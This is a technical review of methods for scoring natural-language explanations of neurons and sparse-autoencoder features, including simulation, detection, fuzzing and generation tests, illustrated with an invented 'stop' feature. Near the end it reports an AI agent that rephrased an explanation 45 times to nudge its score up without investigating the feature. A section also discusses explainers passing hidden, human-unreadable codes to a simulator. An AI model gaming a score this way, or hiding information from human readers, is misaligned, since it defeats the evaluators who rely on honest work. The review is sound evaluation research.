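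The invented "stop" feature shows why calibration matters here. The example assumes that the feature always fires at the same strength and that the disturbance to the output grows with the square of the activation error. Overwriting the feature with its average then disturbs the output in 100 passages. The broad description predicts those 100 correctly but wrongly predicts activation in 900 others, so its ablation score is $1-900/100=-8$. Calibration over the whole collection would shrink every prediction to a tenth of its size, because the feature fires on only one "stop" in ten. The errors would then be 0.9 in 100 passages and 0.1 in 900, raising the score to about 0.10.

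That is also the square of the broad description's correlation, 0.31. The two measures always have this relationship under these assumptions, which may be why Bills and colleagues found correlation a reasonable proxy for ablation scoring. They mostly used correlation because ablation scoring takes a lot of compute. The agreement should be weaker for a neuron that affects the output strongly in some contexts and hardly at all in others.

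*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* takes the result to show that correlation is a proxy for causal importance, but that goes too far. The formula divides by the neuron's own effect, so an unimportant neuron can get a perfect score. It also tests whether a description predicts the neuron's activations well enough to stand in for them, and a description can do that without any mention of what the neuron causes. (When *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested causal claims directly, even the most confident of these explanations had little or no causal effect.)

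Small errors in simulated activations add up when many units are replaced at once. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI replaced an SAE's entire encoder with simulated activations, which almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

### Simulators trained for the task

In October 2024 the research lab Transluce applied the method to the 458,752 neurons of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choi, Huang and colleagues found prompted simulators too slow for this task (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, 2024), so they fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to directly output a value from 0 to 10 at every token. They trained it on descriptions paired with real activations. A second round of training used only the descriptions that the first simulator had scored highest.

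A fast simulator makes it practical to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each neuron, Choi and colleagues had the explainer, a small GPT-4o model, write up to 50 candidates from varied prompts, and used the simulator to pick the best. They then fine-tuned the explainer on the chosen descriptions and used it to write 25 candidates for every neuron. They described strong positive and strong negative activations separately. The average score of the best candidate followed a power law in the number of candidates, with most of the gain coming from the early candidates. The explainer also did better when shown highlighted tokens instead of the original column of numbers.

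On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, could see the simulator's scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the automated method. Scores fell until layer 11 and then rose, rather than declining steadily with depth as before.

The difference between 0.151 in 2023 and 0.61 does not show that explanations became four times better, because the explained model, the text and the simulator were all different. Changing the simulator alone can have a large effect. When a prompted Llama-3.1-70B replaced the fine-tuned simulator, the score for the same automated descriptions dropped from 0.61 to 0.38. Chen kept GPT-4's original explanations and passages for 400 of the GPT-2 neurons and varied only the simulator. The explanations scored 0.160 with GPT-4,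 0.125 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Simulation scores are useful for comparing descriptions under the same simulator, but a score is hard to interpret unless the simulator is named.

### Where simulation is in use now

Researchers still use simulation in 2026, although methods that need less compute have replaced it for much of the work on SAEs. It was one of the four metrics that van der Ben and colleagues compared in July. They had Gemini Flash write its predictions as a list of numbers instead of averaging over probabilities. This is a common compromise because the probabilities that the original method needs are unavailable for most commercial models. The paper describes the predictions as token-level, but its prompt refers to how strongly the feature would activate on "each text".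 *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the same correlation on held-out text to score explanations of neurons that respond to several things.

In research on image models, simulation is now scored over whole datasets. *LINE* (2026) follows a method that Oikarinen and Weng published in 2024. Its simulator is SigLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activations over the validation images of ImageNet or Places365. Using the full set is practical because the simulator makes only one prediction per image. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that using human raters instead would cost roughly $600 per description, with three raters and 50,000 images.

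### What a vague description scores

Language-model work has mostly continued to use top-and-random sampling, under which a broad description can score as well as an exact one. Suppose the test set for the "stop" feature has its five strongest passages and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. Suppose also that the simulator follows every description perfectly, giving the same high value to each token the description covers and 0 to the rest. For a feature active on so few tokens, the correlation is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$, with both computed over tokens.

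| Description | Five strongest and five random passages | All 100,000 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 1 in most tests | 0.32 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 0.77 if three of the five fit | 0.77 |
| Vacuous: English text | 0 | 0 |
| False: recipes for rye bread | 0 | 0 |

Again, the broad description loses points only if a random passage contains a harmless "stop". The chance that none of five random passages does is $0.991^5$, or about 96%, and even when one does, the correlation falls only to 0.91.

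Choi and colleagues included random passages to penalize broad descriptions, but they used only five, alongside twenty strongly activating ones, so the same arithmetic applies. The problem matters more in their pipeline because they also use the score to select descriptions. If "stop" and "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" are both among the 25 candidates, they usually score about the same, and small quirks of the simulator determine which one goes into the database and the explainer's training data. After trying out their descriptions, they called for a scoring metric based on precision, since steering a model requires knowing about related contexts in which a feature is *not* active.

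False and empty descriptions score poorly on either test set. This is also true with real simulators. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that each of the 400 neurons had another's, Jev's mean score fell from 0.197 to 0.017.

A description can also be vague by naming only a topic. A simulator that reads "text about warfare" may raise its predictions for every token of a war report without knowing which tokens matter. Chen splits the pooled correlation into two parts that show how much this can earn:

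$$r=\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w\;+\;\eta\,\hat\eta\;r_b$$

The first part of the score comes from finding the right tokens within passages, and the second from finding the right passages. $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the true and predicted activations after subtracting those averages. If the simulator predicts the same value for all tokens within each passage, the first part is zero and the score cannot exceed $\eta$.

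For the "stop" feature, which is active on one token in 64 even in its best passages, $\eta$ is only about 0.09 on the ten-passage test. Simulation is strict about topics in this case, which is an advantage over methods that judge whole passages. But many neurons are active over longer stretches. On the 400 GPT-2 neurons, $\eta$ averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's actual score of 0.160. Even a rule based only on the order of the passages in OpenAI's files scored 0.227. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 also came from the second part of the formula.

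### Faint activations and several triggers

Correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations. Suppose the "stop" feature reaches 10 after "don't", in 60 passages, but only 2 after "won't", in the other 40. Over the whole collection, the narrow description, which leaves out "won't", now scores 0.99 instead of 0.77. The exact description scores 0.87, because it doesn't include the difference in strength, so the simulator predicts the same value for both cases. The less complete description therefore scores higher even without top-and-random sampling. With that sampling, the five strongest passages would all contain "don't", and the narrow description would get a perfect score.

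This isn't obviously wrong. Faint activations may be noise, and EleutherAI found that they tend to be less related to what an SAE feature mainly represents. But Choi and colleagues sometimes saw model behaviour that depended on neurons activating well below their maximum. Their descriptions were written from the strongest examples and mostly tested on them, so they might not apply at those lower levels.

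Units with several triggers have a similar problem. If a neuron responds equally often and equally strongly to four unrelated things, a perfect description of one of them has a recall of a quarter and scores 0.5 over all text. On top-and-random data, the score depends on which triggers supply the strongest passages. If they all come from one trigger, its description scores 1 and the test misses the other three. A description that lists all four would score 1 on any test set, because correlation doesn't penalize long descriptions or ones that combine several ideas. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the mixed meanings of neurons in image models, allows only one concept per unit, so a mixed unit can't get a high score from a list. It also correlates over all held-out images, so the unit can't get a high score from its top images alone.

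### Explanations that only the simulator can read

A high simulation score means that the simulator could use the explanation, but a person might not be able to. In principle, the explainer could choose words that convey information to another language model through associations no human reader would notice, which is usually called steganography. The risk is greater when the explainer and simulator are the same model, as in the original work, and greater still when training rewards higher scores.

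Bills and colleagues found that people prefer the explanations that score higher. This makes it unlikely that the 2023 scores came mainly from a hidden code, since people would have no particular reason to prefer text that works as a code. But a preference between two explanations doesn't show that people could predict the neuron's activations from the better one, and part of a readable explanation's score can still come from something else. The finding also applies only to the explanations that people compared, which came from a prompted GPT-4 that wasn't trained against the simulator.

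Transluce's pipeline included that training, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a fine-tuned simulator can learn patterns linking descriptions to activations that people can't interpret, and then favour descriptions that use them. Their best evidence against a serious problem comes from the second simulator, the prompted Llama-3.1-70B, which had not been trained on such descriptions. It still scored the automated descriptions higher than the expert's, by 0.38 to 0.34, but the lead was smaller, and the automated description won on 65 neurons out of 100 instead of 75. Patterns specific to the explainer and the fine-tuned simulator should not have helped the automated descriptions with the prompted simulator, but patterns that language models share with each other and not with people could still have raised their scores.

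One of Choi and colleagues' examples is somewhere between an explanation and a code. For a neuron in the last layer, the candidate "tokens with specific capitalized letters" scored 0.28, while a bare list of word fragments, among them "ab", "stab", "CAB" and "EB", scored 0.86. The list is readable and probably describes the neuron better, but it leaves the reader to work out the rule, and a simulator can match fragments without the rule. Choi and colleagues suggest collecting people's predictions of activations from descriptions and training the simulator on those. An easier check would be to have someone paraphrase the winning descriptions and then score the paraphrases, since a score that depended on particular wording should drop.

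## Sorting activating from non-activating examples: detection and fuzzing

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, although nearly all the right answers are zero. Paulo and colleagues set the scorer an easier task. They treat an explanation as a binary classifier, so a good one should let a scorer separate the text on which a unit is active from the text on which it is silent. Four of their scoring methods work this way: detection, fuzzing, surprisal scoring and embedding scoring. (Their fifth, intervention scoring, is about what a feature does to the model's output.)

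A classifier ignores how strongly a unit fires. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little, because SAE features are so sparse that a yes-or-no prediction captures most of their variance. Suppose a perfect classifier predicts the mean nonzero activation $m$ whenever the feature is active, and zero otherwise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the nonzero activations and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of the variance it captures is

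$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,m^2}{(1-\pi)\,m^2+s^2}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1+s^2/m^2}\quad\text{for small }\pi$$

The share depends mostly on how much the nonzero activations vary, and hardly at all on how rarely the feature fires. It is 80% if $s$ is half of $m$, and 50% if the two are equal. For the version of the "stop" feature that reaches 10 after "don't" but only 2 after "won't", it is 75%. So the argument works for features that fire at a fairly even strength, but sparsity alone isn't enough. The practical case for classification is stronger, since yes-or-no answers take so little compute that a tester can use many more passages, including weakly activating and non-activating ones.

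### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, the scorer reads the description and five passages in random order, and returns a list of five ones and zeros, with a 1 for each passage that it thinks activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues repeat this until the scorer has judged 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers on both sides, this is the balanced accuracy:

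$$\text{detection}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{100}+\frac{TN}{100}\right)$$

The scorer doesn't have to find the token that activates the feature. A description that gives only a topic, such as "recipes", could therefore get a perfect score for a feature that fires on the word "oven" in recipes and nowhere else.

Fuzzing tests whether a description fits the specific tokens on which a feature activates. The scorer again gets a description and five passages, but some words in each passage are marked, and it answers 1 for a passage only if every marked word fits the description. In one worked example from the prompt, the description is about American football positions and the sentence is about offensive line coaches. The marked words are "about" and "men", so the right answer is 0 even though the sentence is about football. In EleutherAI's 2024 version, all 70 passages for a feature activate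 it. Fifty have marks on the tokens where the feature is active, and 20 have marks on randomly chosen tokens where it is inactive. The score is again balanced accuracy, with correctly marked passages as the positives.

Fuzzing of this kind can't test whether a description has the context right. Every passage with a marked "stop" is one in which the feature really did fire on "stop", so the broad description of the invented feature gets a perfect score. Here are the scores from a scorer that follows each description exactly:

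| Description | Detection, random negatives | Detection, half the negatives contain "stop" | Detection, all negatives contain "stop" | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 0.995 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Vacuous: English text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| False: recipes for rye bread | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

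The empty description and the false one both score 0.50, because the scorer answers yes to everything in one case and no to everything in the other. A low score therefore doesn't show which of these failures occurred.

In practice, scorers don't follow descriptions exactly. EleutherAI found in 2024 that its scorer did badly on the wrongly marked passages, and suspected that the task was too hard for the model. The instructions also leave unclear how literally to read a description. The worked example for detection describes words for football positions, "specifically the tight end position", but its answer key accepts a sentence about tackles and guards and rejects one about a defensive end. A scorer that reads descriptions loosely won't penalize one for being too narrow, and it may accept non-activating examples that the exact description excludes.

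Running both tests on the same description can show where it fails. One feature of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, is mostly active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". It was described as verbs that link a subject to additional information, and this description scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could tell that a marked "is" fitted the description, but linking verbs appear in all kinds of text, and the description was too vague about context for the scorer to pick out the right passages.

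### Surprisal and embedding

Surprisal scoring never asks the scorer for a judgment. It uses the fact that a language model assigns a probability to any text, and that a relevant description in front of a passage should make the passage more probable. For a passage $x$ and a description $z$, Paulo and colleagues compute

$$v(x,z)=\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed placeholder, "Various unrelated sentences". If a passage has a log-probability of $-60$ after the placeholder and $-57$ after the description, its value is 3. The output is one such number per passage, and the score is the AUC for telling activating passages $x^+$ from non-activating passages $x^-$:

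$$\text{surprisal score}=P\big(v(x^+,z)>v(x^-,z)\big)+\tfrac{1}{2}P\big(v(x^+,z)=v(x^-,z)\big)$$

The subtraction matters because some passages are easy to predict under any description. The description "English text" should raise the probability of all English passages by about the same amount, so it should score close to 0.5.

Embedding scoring treats the description as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the description and each passage into vectors $e(z)$ and $e(x)$, placed so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

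$$u(x,z)=\frac{e(z)\cdot e(x)}{\|e(z)\|\,\|e(x)\|}$$

and the score is again an AUC, with $u$ in place of $v$. This suits features about topics better than features about grammar. A Gemma feature described as logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but only 0.43 on embedding. Sentences that contain "plus" can be about anything, and they don't resemble a description of conjunctions. A feature described as words for direction, movement or progression had the opposite result, with 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of its passages did mention motion, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

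### What the scores cost and how well they agree with people

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 3.1 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

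Embedding scoring needs about 4,000 tokens per feature, or $50 for all 100,000 features. The prices are out of date, but the ratios between them depend mainly on the number of tokens. Detection and fuzzing also gain little from an expensive scorer. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same median fuzzing score, 0.76, and similar detection scores, 0.74 and 0.72. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gave 0.70 on both.

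Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human judgment by having people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular passages, 700 passages in all. The four possible ratings, from lowest to highest, were that the description was unrelated to the text, was vaguely related to it, was incomplete, or described the activation of the tokens. Each feature's human score was its average rating over at least five passages. These averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation, 0.59 with detection, 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding.

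With only 81 features, each correlation has a margin of error of more than 0.1, so the order of the top three scores is uncertain, though the gap between them and the bottom two is probably real. The rating scale may also favour fuzzing, since its top rating is about tokens. The scale can hardly detect vagueness, since "the word 'stop'" deserves the top rating on any passage containing "don't stop", even if the feature responds only to the full phrase. The study is decent evidence that fuzzing can detect descriptions that don't fit, but weak evidence that any of these scores can detect descriptions that are too broad.

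The scoring methods also rank descriptions differently. On 800 descriptions of Gemma features, fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation, but detection had a correlation of only 0.44 with it. Surprisal and embedding correlated at 0.79 with each other, but surprisal correlated with simulation at 0.15 and embedding at 0.28. For this reason, Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one method, with embedding as a quick first filter.

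### Rating the fit at each activation strength

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used graded ratings instead of yes-or-no judgments. They trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and wrote a rubric for how well a feature's description matches a piece of text on which the feature is active. Claude 3 Opus applied the rubric to roughly 1,000 activations of each of four features, and the researchers checked some of the ratings by hand. They plotted how often each rating occurred at each level of activation.

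The plots show where along the activation range a description stops being true, which a single score does not show. For a feature described as the Golden Gate Bridge, nearly all of the strongest activations were on mentions of the bridge. Some weaker ones were on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use a weak activation to represent low confidence or a loosely related idea, that the SAE may have separated its features imperfectly, or that the description may be slightly wrong in a way that is only visible at weak activations. They are not very worried about the weak activations, since the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most.

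Templeton and colleagues, like Bricken and colleagues, use "specificity" for what is really recall, since the grader reads only text that activates the feature. The broad description of the "stop" feature would score as well as the exact one at every activation strength. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring how reliably a feature fires on text that matches its description, partly because it is hard to produce such text without bias. As a basic check, they ran the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge through the model in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each one. They chose the four features for their straightforward descriptions, so the results don't indicate how a typical feature would score.

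### The negatives set the price of vagueness

Detection does include silent passages, so in principle it can punish a broad description. Whether it does depends on which silent passages the tester picks. In the table of scores for the invented feature, the broad description drops from 0.995 to 0.50 although the description, the feature and the activating passages never change. If $h$ is the share of negatives that contain a harmless "stop", its score is

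$$\frac{1}{2}\big(1+(1-h)\big)=1-\frac{h}{2}$$

With random negatives $h$ is about 0.009. The narrow description stays at 0.80 throughout, so it overtakes the broad one once $h$ passes 0.4.

More random negatives would not help much. Even with 100, there is a 40% chance that none contains the word "stop", and each one that does lowers the broad description's score by only half a percentage point. Paulo and colleagues conclude that random negatives cannot show whether a feature responds to a token in general or only in a certain context.

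According to *SAEExplainer* (2026), Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with machine-written descriptions, describes one feature as web development instructions, but the feature is really about the programming language Dart. Few random passages are web development instructions, so the label would probably score well against random negatives. Using web development tutorials for other languages as negatives would reveal the error, because they fit the label but don't involve Dart.

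EleutherAI proposed finding such hard negatives automatically by using passages that activate a feature's neighbours, the features whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to its own. Neighbours are a promising source because large SAEs tend to split one broad feature into several related ones. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in an SAE with one million features, two in one with four million, and eleven in one with 34 million. A description that only mentions San Francisco would fit all eleven. Hard negatives should therefore also catch labels like the "plural nouns" that McCann found on 101 features, if some of those features are neighbours. One flaw in the method is that neighbours often fire on the same passages, which EleutherAI's first version didn't fully account for.

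*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scored the same descriptions against both random and hard negatives. For randomly chosen features of Gemma 2 9B, with one language model writing the descriptions and another scoring them, the mean detection AUC was 0.777 with random negatives and 0.675 with hard ones. Chance is 0.5, so the margin above chance shrank by more than a third. On five other models with over a billion parameters, the drop was between 0.07 and 0.09.

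Hard negatives can also change which SAE looks better. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the features with the largest effect on the model's predictions scored 0.586 in a standard SAE and 0.699 in one trained after removing the most dominant direction from the activations. With hard negatives, the two SAEs scored nearly the same, at 0.625 and 0.621. On Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, the modified SAE scored higher with both kinds of negatives.

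Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, use similarity to find close negative sentences, which they report are more effective at falsifying explanations than random ones. They argue that existing explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore features with several meanings, so they write each explanation as a set of components instead of one loose phrase, and refine it step by step with a tree-based search. They report that both changes improve explanations, and that the close negatives expose biases in existing methods. Separate components should also make explanations less broad when a feature fires on two unrelated things, because an explainer that has to cover both in one phrase is likely to choose a vague one.

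There is no correct proportion of hard negatives. The broad description scores 0.75 because half the negatives contain "stop", and a test with a different proportion could just as reasonably give it 0.6 or 0.9. Such scores can rank descriptions tested on the same passages, but estimating how often a description will be wrong on ordinary text requires its precision on that text.

Gao and colleagues got closer to this by replacing English descriptions with explanations from Neuron to Graph, which are short sequences of words with wildcards, such as "don't stop" or "won't stop". A computer can match these patterns against a large amount of text without a language model as scorer, so measuring both precision and recall takes little compute. But the patterns can express much less than a sentence can, and Gao and colleagues left to future work the problem of estimating precision for arbitrary English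 descriptions with similarly little compute.

### Narrow from the top, broad from the whole range

The choice of passages also matters when the explainer writes the description. Paulo and colleagues compared explainers that saw only a feature's strongest examples with explainers that saw examples from the whole activation range. One feature activated most strongly on the word "buffer". The explainer that saw only the top examples described it as being about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. The explainer that saw the whole range added zones and cushions, "buff", and the television character Buffy. The wider description scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrow one.

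For another feature, the result was reversed. The top examples led to a description about food, leftovers and eating, which scored 0.89. Examples from the whole range led to a vague description about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely above chance. Including the weaker examples apparently obscured the pattern.

Explanations written from examples drawn evenly across the activation range scored slightly higher than those written from top examples on fuzzing (medians of 0.77 and 0.73) and detection (0.74 and 0.72), but slightly lower on embedding (0.68 and 0.70). Explanations written from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the weakly activating ones.

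Descriptions written from examples across the whole activation range may score higher partly because of how the test is built. Its activating passages span all strengths, so a narrow description loses points for every passage it fails to cover, while a broad description loses almost none on random negatives. Paulo and colleagues are right that testing only on top examples would hide what narrow descriptions miss. But the test would also need hard negatives to show whether sampling the whole range produces better descriptions or just broader ones.

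### A manual review of fifty explanations

Delphi, EleutherAI's software for this pipeline, is now a common way to label features. In the fall 2025 round of the SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked its explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They required an explanation to cover most of the feature's activations, stay within one or two short sentences, hold in edge cases, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect the feature has on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 explanations (38%) failed at least one criterion.

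Seven of the nineteen were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input although the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, including one that described "short substrings" when the feature responds to tokens ending in "u". The remaining three were unclear or far too long, including an 89-word list of days and times that the reviewers could express in 14 words. The 38% figure covers one layer of one small model and depends on strict criteria and the reviewers' judgment. It would be lower if only false descriptions counted as failures.

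Parkhamchuk and Payne then scored explanations that human experts had written carefully to meet the same criteria. On 27 features, the human explanations averaged 58% on detection and Delphi's averaged 85%. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5%. The human version also included "thus far" and "to date", specified which word in each phrase was active, and scored 59%.

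The extra phrases can hardly explain such a large drop. Every passage with "so far" fits both descriptions, and "thus far" and "to date" are too rare to appear in many random negatives, so a scorer that applied the human version correctly should have done about as well. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications confused the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, detection penalizes precise wording that a weak scorer can't apply, in addition to penalizing vagueness too little.

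They saw the consequences when they built an AI agent to investigate features and improve the explanations. The agent could write its own test sentences and change a feature's activation to see the effect, but in one run it rephrased the explanation 45 times in a row without investigating the feature any further, raising the score by about 2%. As they adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's.

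## Writing new examples from the explanation

Simulation and detection test a description on text that already exists. In generation scoring, a language model, the generator, reads only the description and writes new text that fits it. The tester runs this text through the network and compares the unit's activations with those on other text, the controls. The network computes the activations, so nobody has to predict them. The test also works for concepts too rare to turn up in an ordinary collection of text.

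### From sentences to images

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, applied an early version to any function that turns text into a single number, from parts of the language model BERT to models of brain regions. GPT-3 read 30 short phrases to which the unit responded strongly and proposed five explanations. For each one it then wrote ten sentences that fitted and ten that didn't. The score is the difference in the unit's average response $f$:

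$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+)]-\mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^-)]}{\sigma_f}$$

where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the response over ordinary text. The method keeps the candidate with the highest score. On 54 artificial units with known meanings, it found the right explanation 88% of the time, compared with 75% when the researchers left out the scoring step.

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, did the same for image models. A text-to-image model draws 50 pictures from a description, and the controls are ordinary photographs. One score is the AUC for telling the two sets apart by the unit's activations. The other is

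$$\text{mean difference}=\frac{\bar A_1-\bar A_0}{\text{sd}(A_0)}$$

where $\bar A_1$ is the average activation on the new images, and $\bar A_0$ and $\text{sd}(A_0)$ are the average and standard deviation on the controls.

For output units of four image classifiers, the correct class name had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for a random class name. Papers such as *LINE* still use CoSy as a benchmark.

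### How broad and narrow descriptions score

For a unit that is simply on or off, both of CoSy's scores depend on the share $p$ of the new examples that activate it. If $\pi$ is the base rate among the controls, and ties count as half, then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{p-\pi}{2}\qquad \text{mean difference}=\frac{p-\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

Here are the scores for the invented "stop" feature, with the whole collection as controls:

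| Description | New passages that activate | Mean difference | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 100% | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| Broad: the word "stop" | 10% | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| Broad, if the generator likes "don't stop" | 70% | 22.1 | 0.85 |
| Narrow: "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 31.6 | 1.00 |
| Vacuous: English text | 0.1% | 0 | 0.50 |
| False: recipes for rye bread | 0% | about 0 | 0.50 |

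The broad description scores poorly because most sentences containing "stop" don't activate the feature. The narrow description gets a perfect score even though it misses 40% of the activating passages. The sentences written from it all contain "don't stop", so the test never includes "won't stop".

The mean difference also rises as units get rarer, which makes it risky for comparing different units, though it can still rank descriptions of the same unit. For example, the broad description's 3.1 is higher than the 3.0 that a *perfect* description would get for a feature active on 10% of passages.

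The third row of the table shows how much the score depends on the generator. The share $p$ is the description's precision on the text the generator writes, which may be quite unlike ordinary text. If most of its "stop" sentences use "don't stop", the score won't reflect most of the description's breadth. If it mostly writes about bus stops, the broad description will score even lower than it should.

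Image generators don't seem to produce more varied pictures for broader descriptions. Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images each for "ladybug", "pug" and all the broader categories above them in WordNet, up to "entity". They found no correlation between how broad a term was and how similar its images were. A description like "animal" could therefore score well for a unit that responds only to dogs, if the generator happened to draw mostly dogs.

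Very vague descriptions scored poorly in CoSy. MILAN, an older labelling method, tends to produce phrases like "white areas" or "nothing", and its average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.65 across six models. But Kopf and colleagues think this is partly because such phrases are hard to draw, so a low score may reflect the generator's limits as well as the description's vagueness.

### Why generated examples favour narrow descriptions

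A generation test labels every generated example as having the concept and every control as lacking it. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that many controls may also have the concept, so the labels are incomplete.

Suppose the generator writes 100 passages from the exact description, and the controls are again the whole collection. The feature is active on all 100 new passages and on 100 controls. Those controls fit the description, but the test counts them as misses, so a perfect description appears to have a recall of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. The narrow description also gets 0.67, so F1 doesn't distinguish the two here, although it handles both kinds of error well when the labels are complete.

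AUC and the mean difference hardly react to 100 mislabelled controls among 100,000, which makes them a sensible choice for this kind of data. For the same reason they hardly react to the activating passages that a narrow description really does miss. (These are the statistics that fail the missing-labels test.)

A strict threshold can make the bias worse. *SAGE* (2025) defines generative accuracy as the share of generated sentences that push a feature's activation above half of the maximum among its top ten examples. For the version of the "stop" feature that reaches 10 after "don't" but only 2 after "won't", the exact description scores 50% if the generator uses both phrases equally often, while the narrow one still scores 100%.

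*SAEExplainer* uses generation as a training signal. Its explainer proposes several descriptions of a feature, a generator writes texts from each, and training favours the description whose texts reach the highest activation. On two layers of Gemma 2 9B, generative accuracy was 46.1% and 54.5%, compared with 21.0% and 27.8% for Neuronpedia's default labels. For the feature about the Dart programming language, the new description also mentions a particular library file, a class called "Zone" and the terms "async" and "Future". A sentence that included all of this reached an activation of 135.5, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6.

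That description is clearly better than "web development", but the reward favors it over plain "Dart code" only because its details push the activation higher. It doesn't measure whether the feature also fires on Dart code without those details. Using the maximum also penalizes broad descriptions less, since one sentence that happens to activate the feature is enough. With ten texts per description, the broad "stop" description would have a 65% chance of at least one hit.

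### Pairing generated text with natural text

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text, then combining the two into F1, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* did. For the "stop" feature, this gives 0.18 for the broad description and 0.75 for the narrow one, the same as on the full collection. But the score still depends on which sentences the generator writes. If 70% of the sentences generated from the broad description contained "don't stop", its F1 would be 0.82, higher than the narrow description's. They also suggest having a second model label all the inputs, including the controls.

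Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, also use both kinds of text but keep the results separate, as four scores:

- **Clarity** is the generation test. It compares generated sentences with natural ones and rescales the AUC to $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, so that chance is 0. A low value means that the description is false or too loose to produce activating text.
- **Responsiveness** uses natural sentences, 50 with the strongest activations and 450 from lower in the range. A language model rates whether each expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and the partial cases drop out. The score is the same rescaled AUC, now between sentences with and without the concept. It catches descriptions that have little to do with the unit.
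- **Purity** is the average precision on the same sentences, ranked by activation. It falls when strong activations occur on text without the concept, as they do when a unit has a second trigger that the description leaves out.
- **Faithfulness** tests whether changing the unit makes the model write about the concept. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that express the concept with the unit set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any setting, the score is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, or 0 if that is negative. It catches descriptions that fit the unit's inputs but not its effect.

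(For clarity, ties have to count as half. The printed formula gives them no credit, so a false description whose sentences all left a sparse feature at zero would score a perfect 1.)

Suppose that the "stop" feature is active on the 50 top sentences and silent on the other 450, that about four of the silent ones contain "stop", and that the generator's sentences are typical of the collection:

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
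|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Broad | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Narrow | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Vacuous | 0 | undefined | 1.00 |

The broad description scores low on clarity and the narrow one on purity, while their responsiveness scores barely differ. "English text" automatically gets full purity because every sentence counts as having the concept. Averaging the scores would hide these differences.

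Puri and colleagues found a real example of a description that was too broad. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but clarity was low, presumably because a generator prompted with "belt" mostly produces text about belts that people wear.

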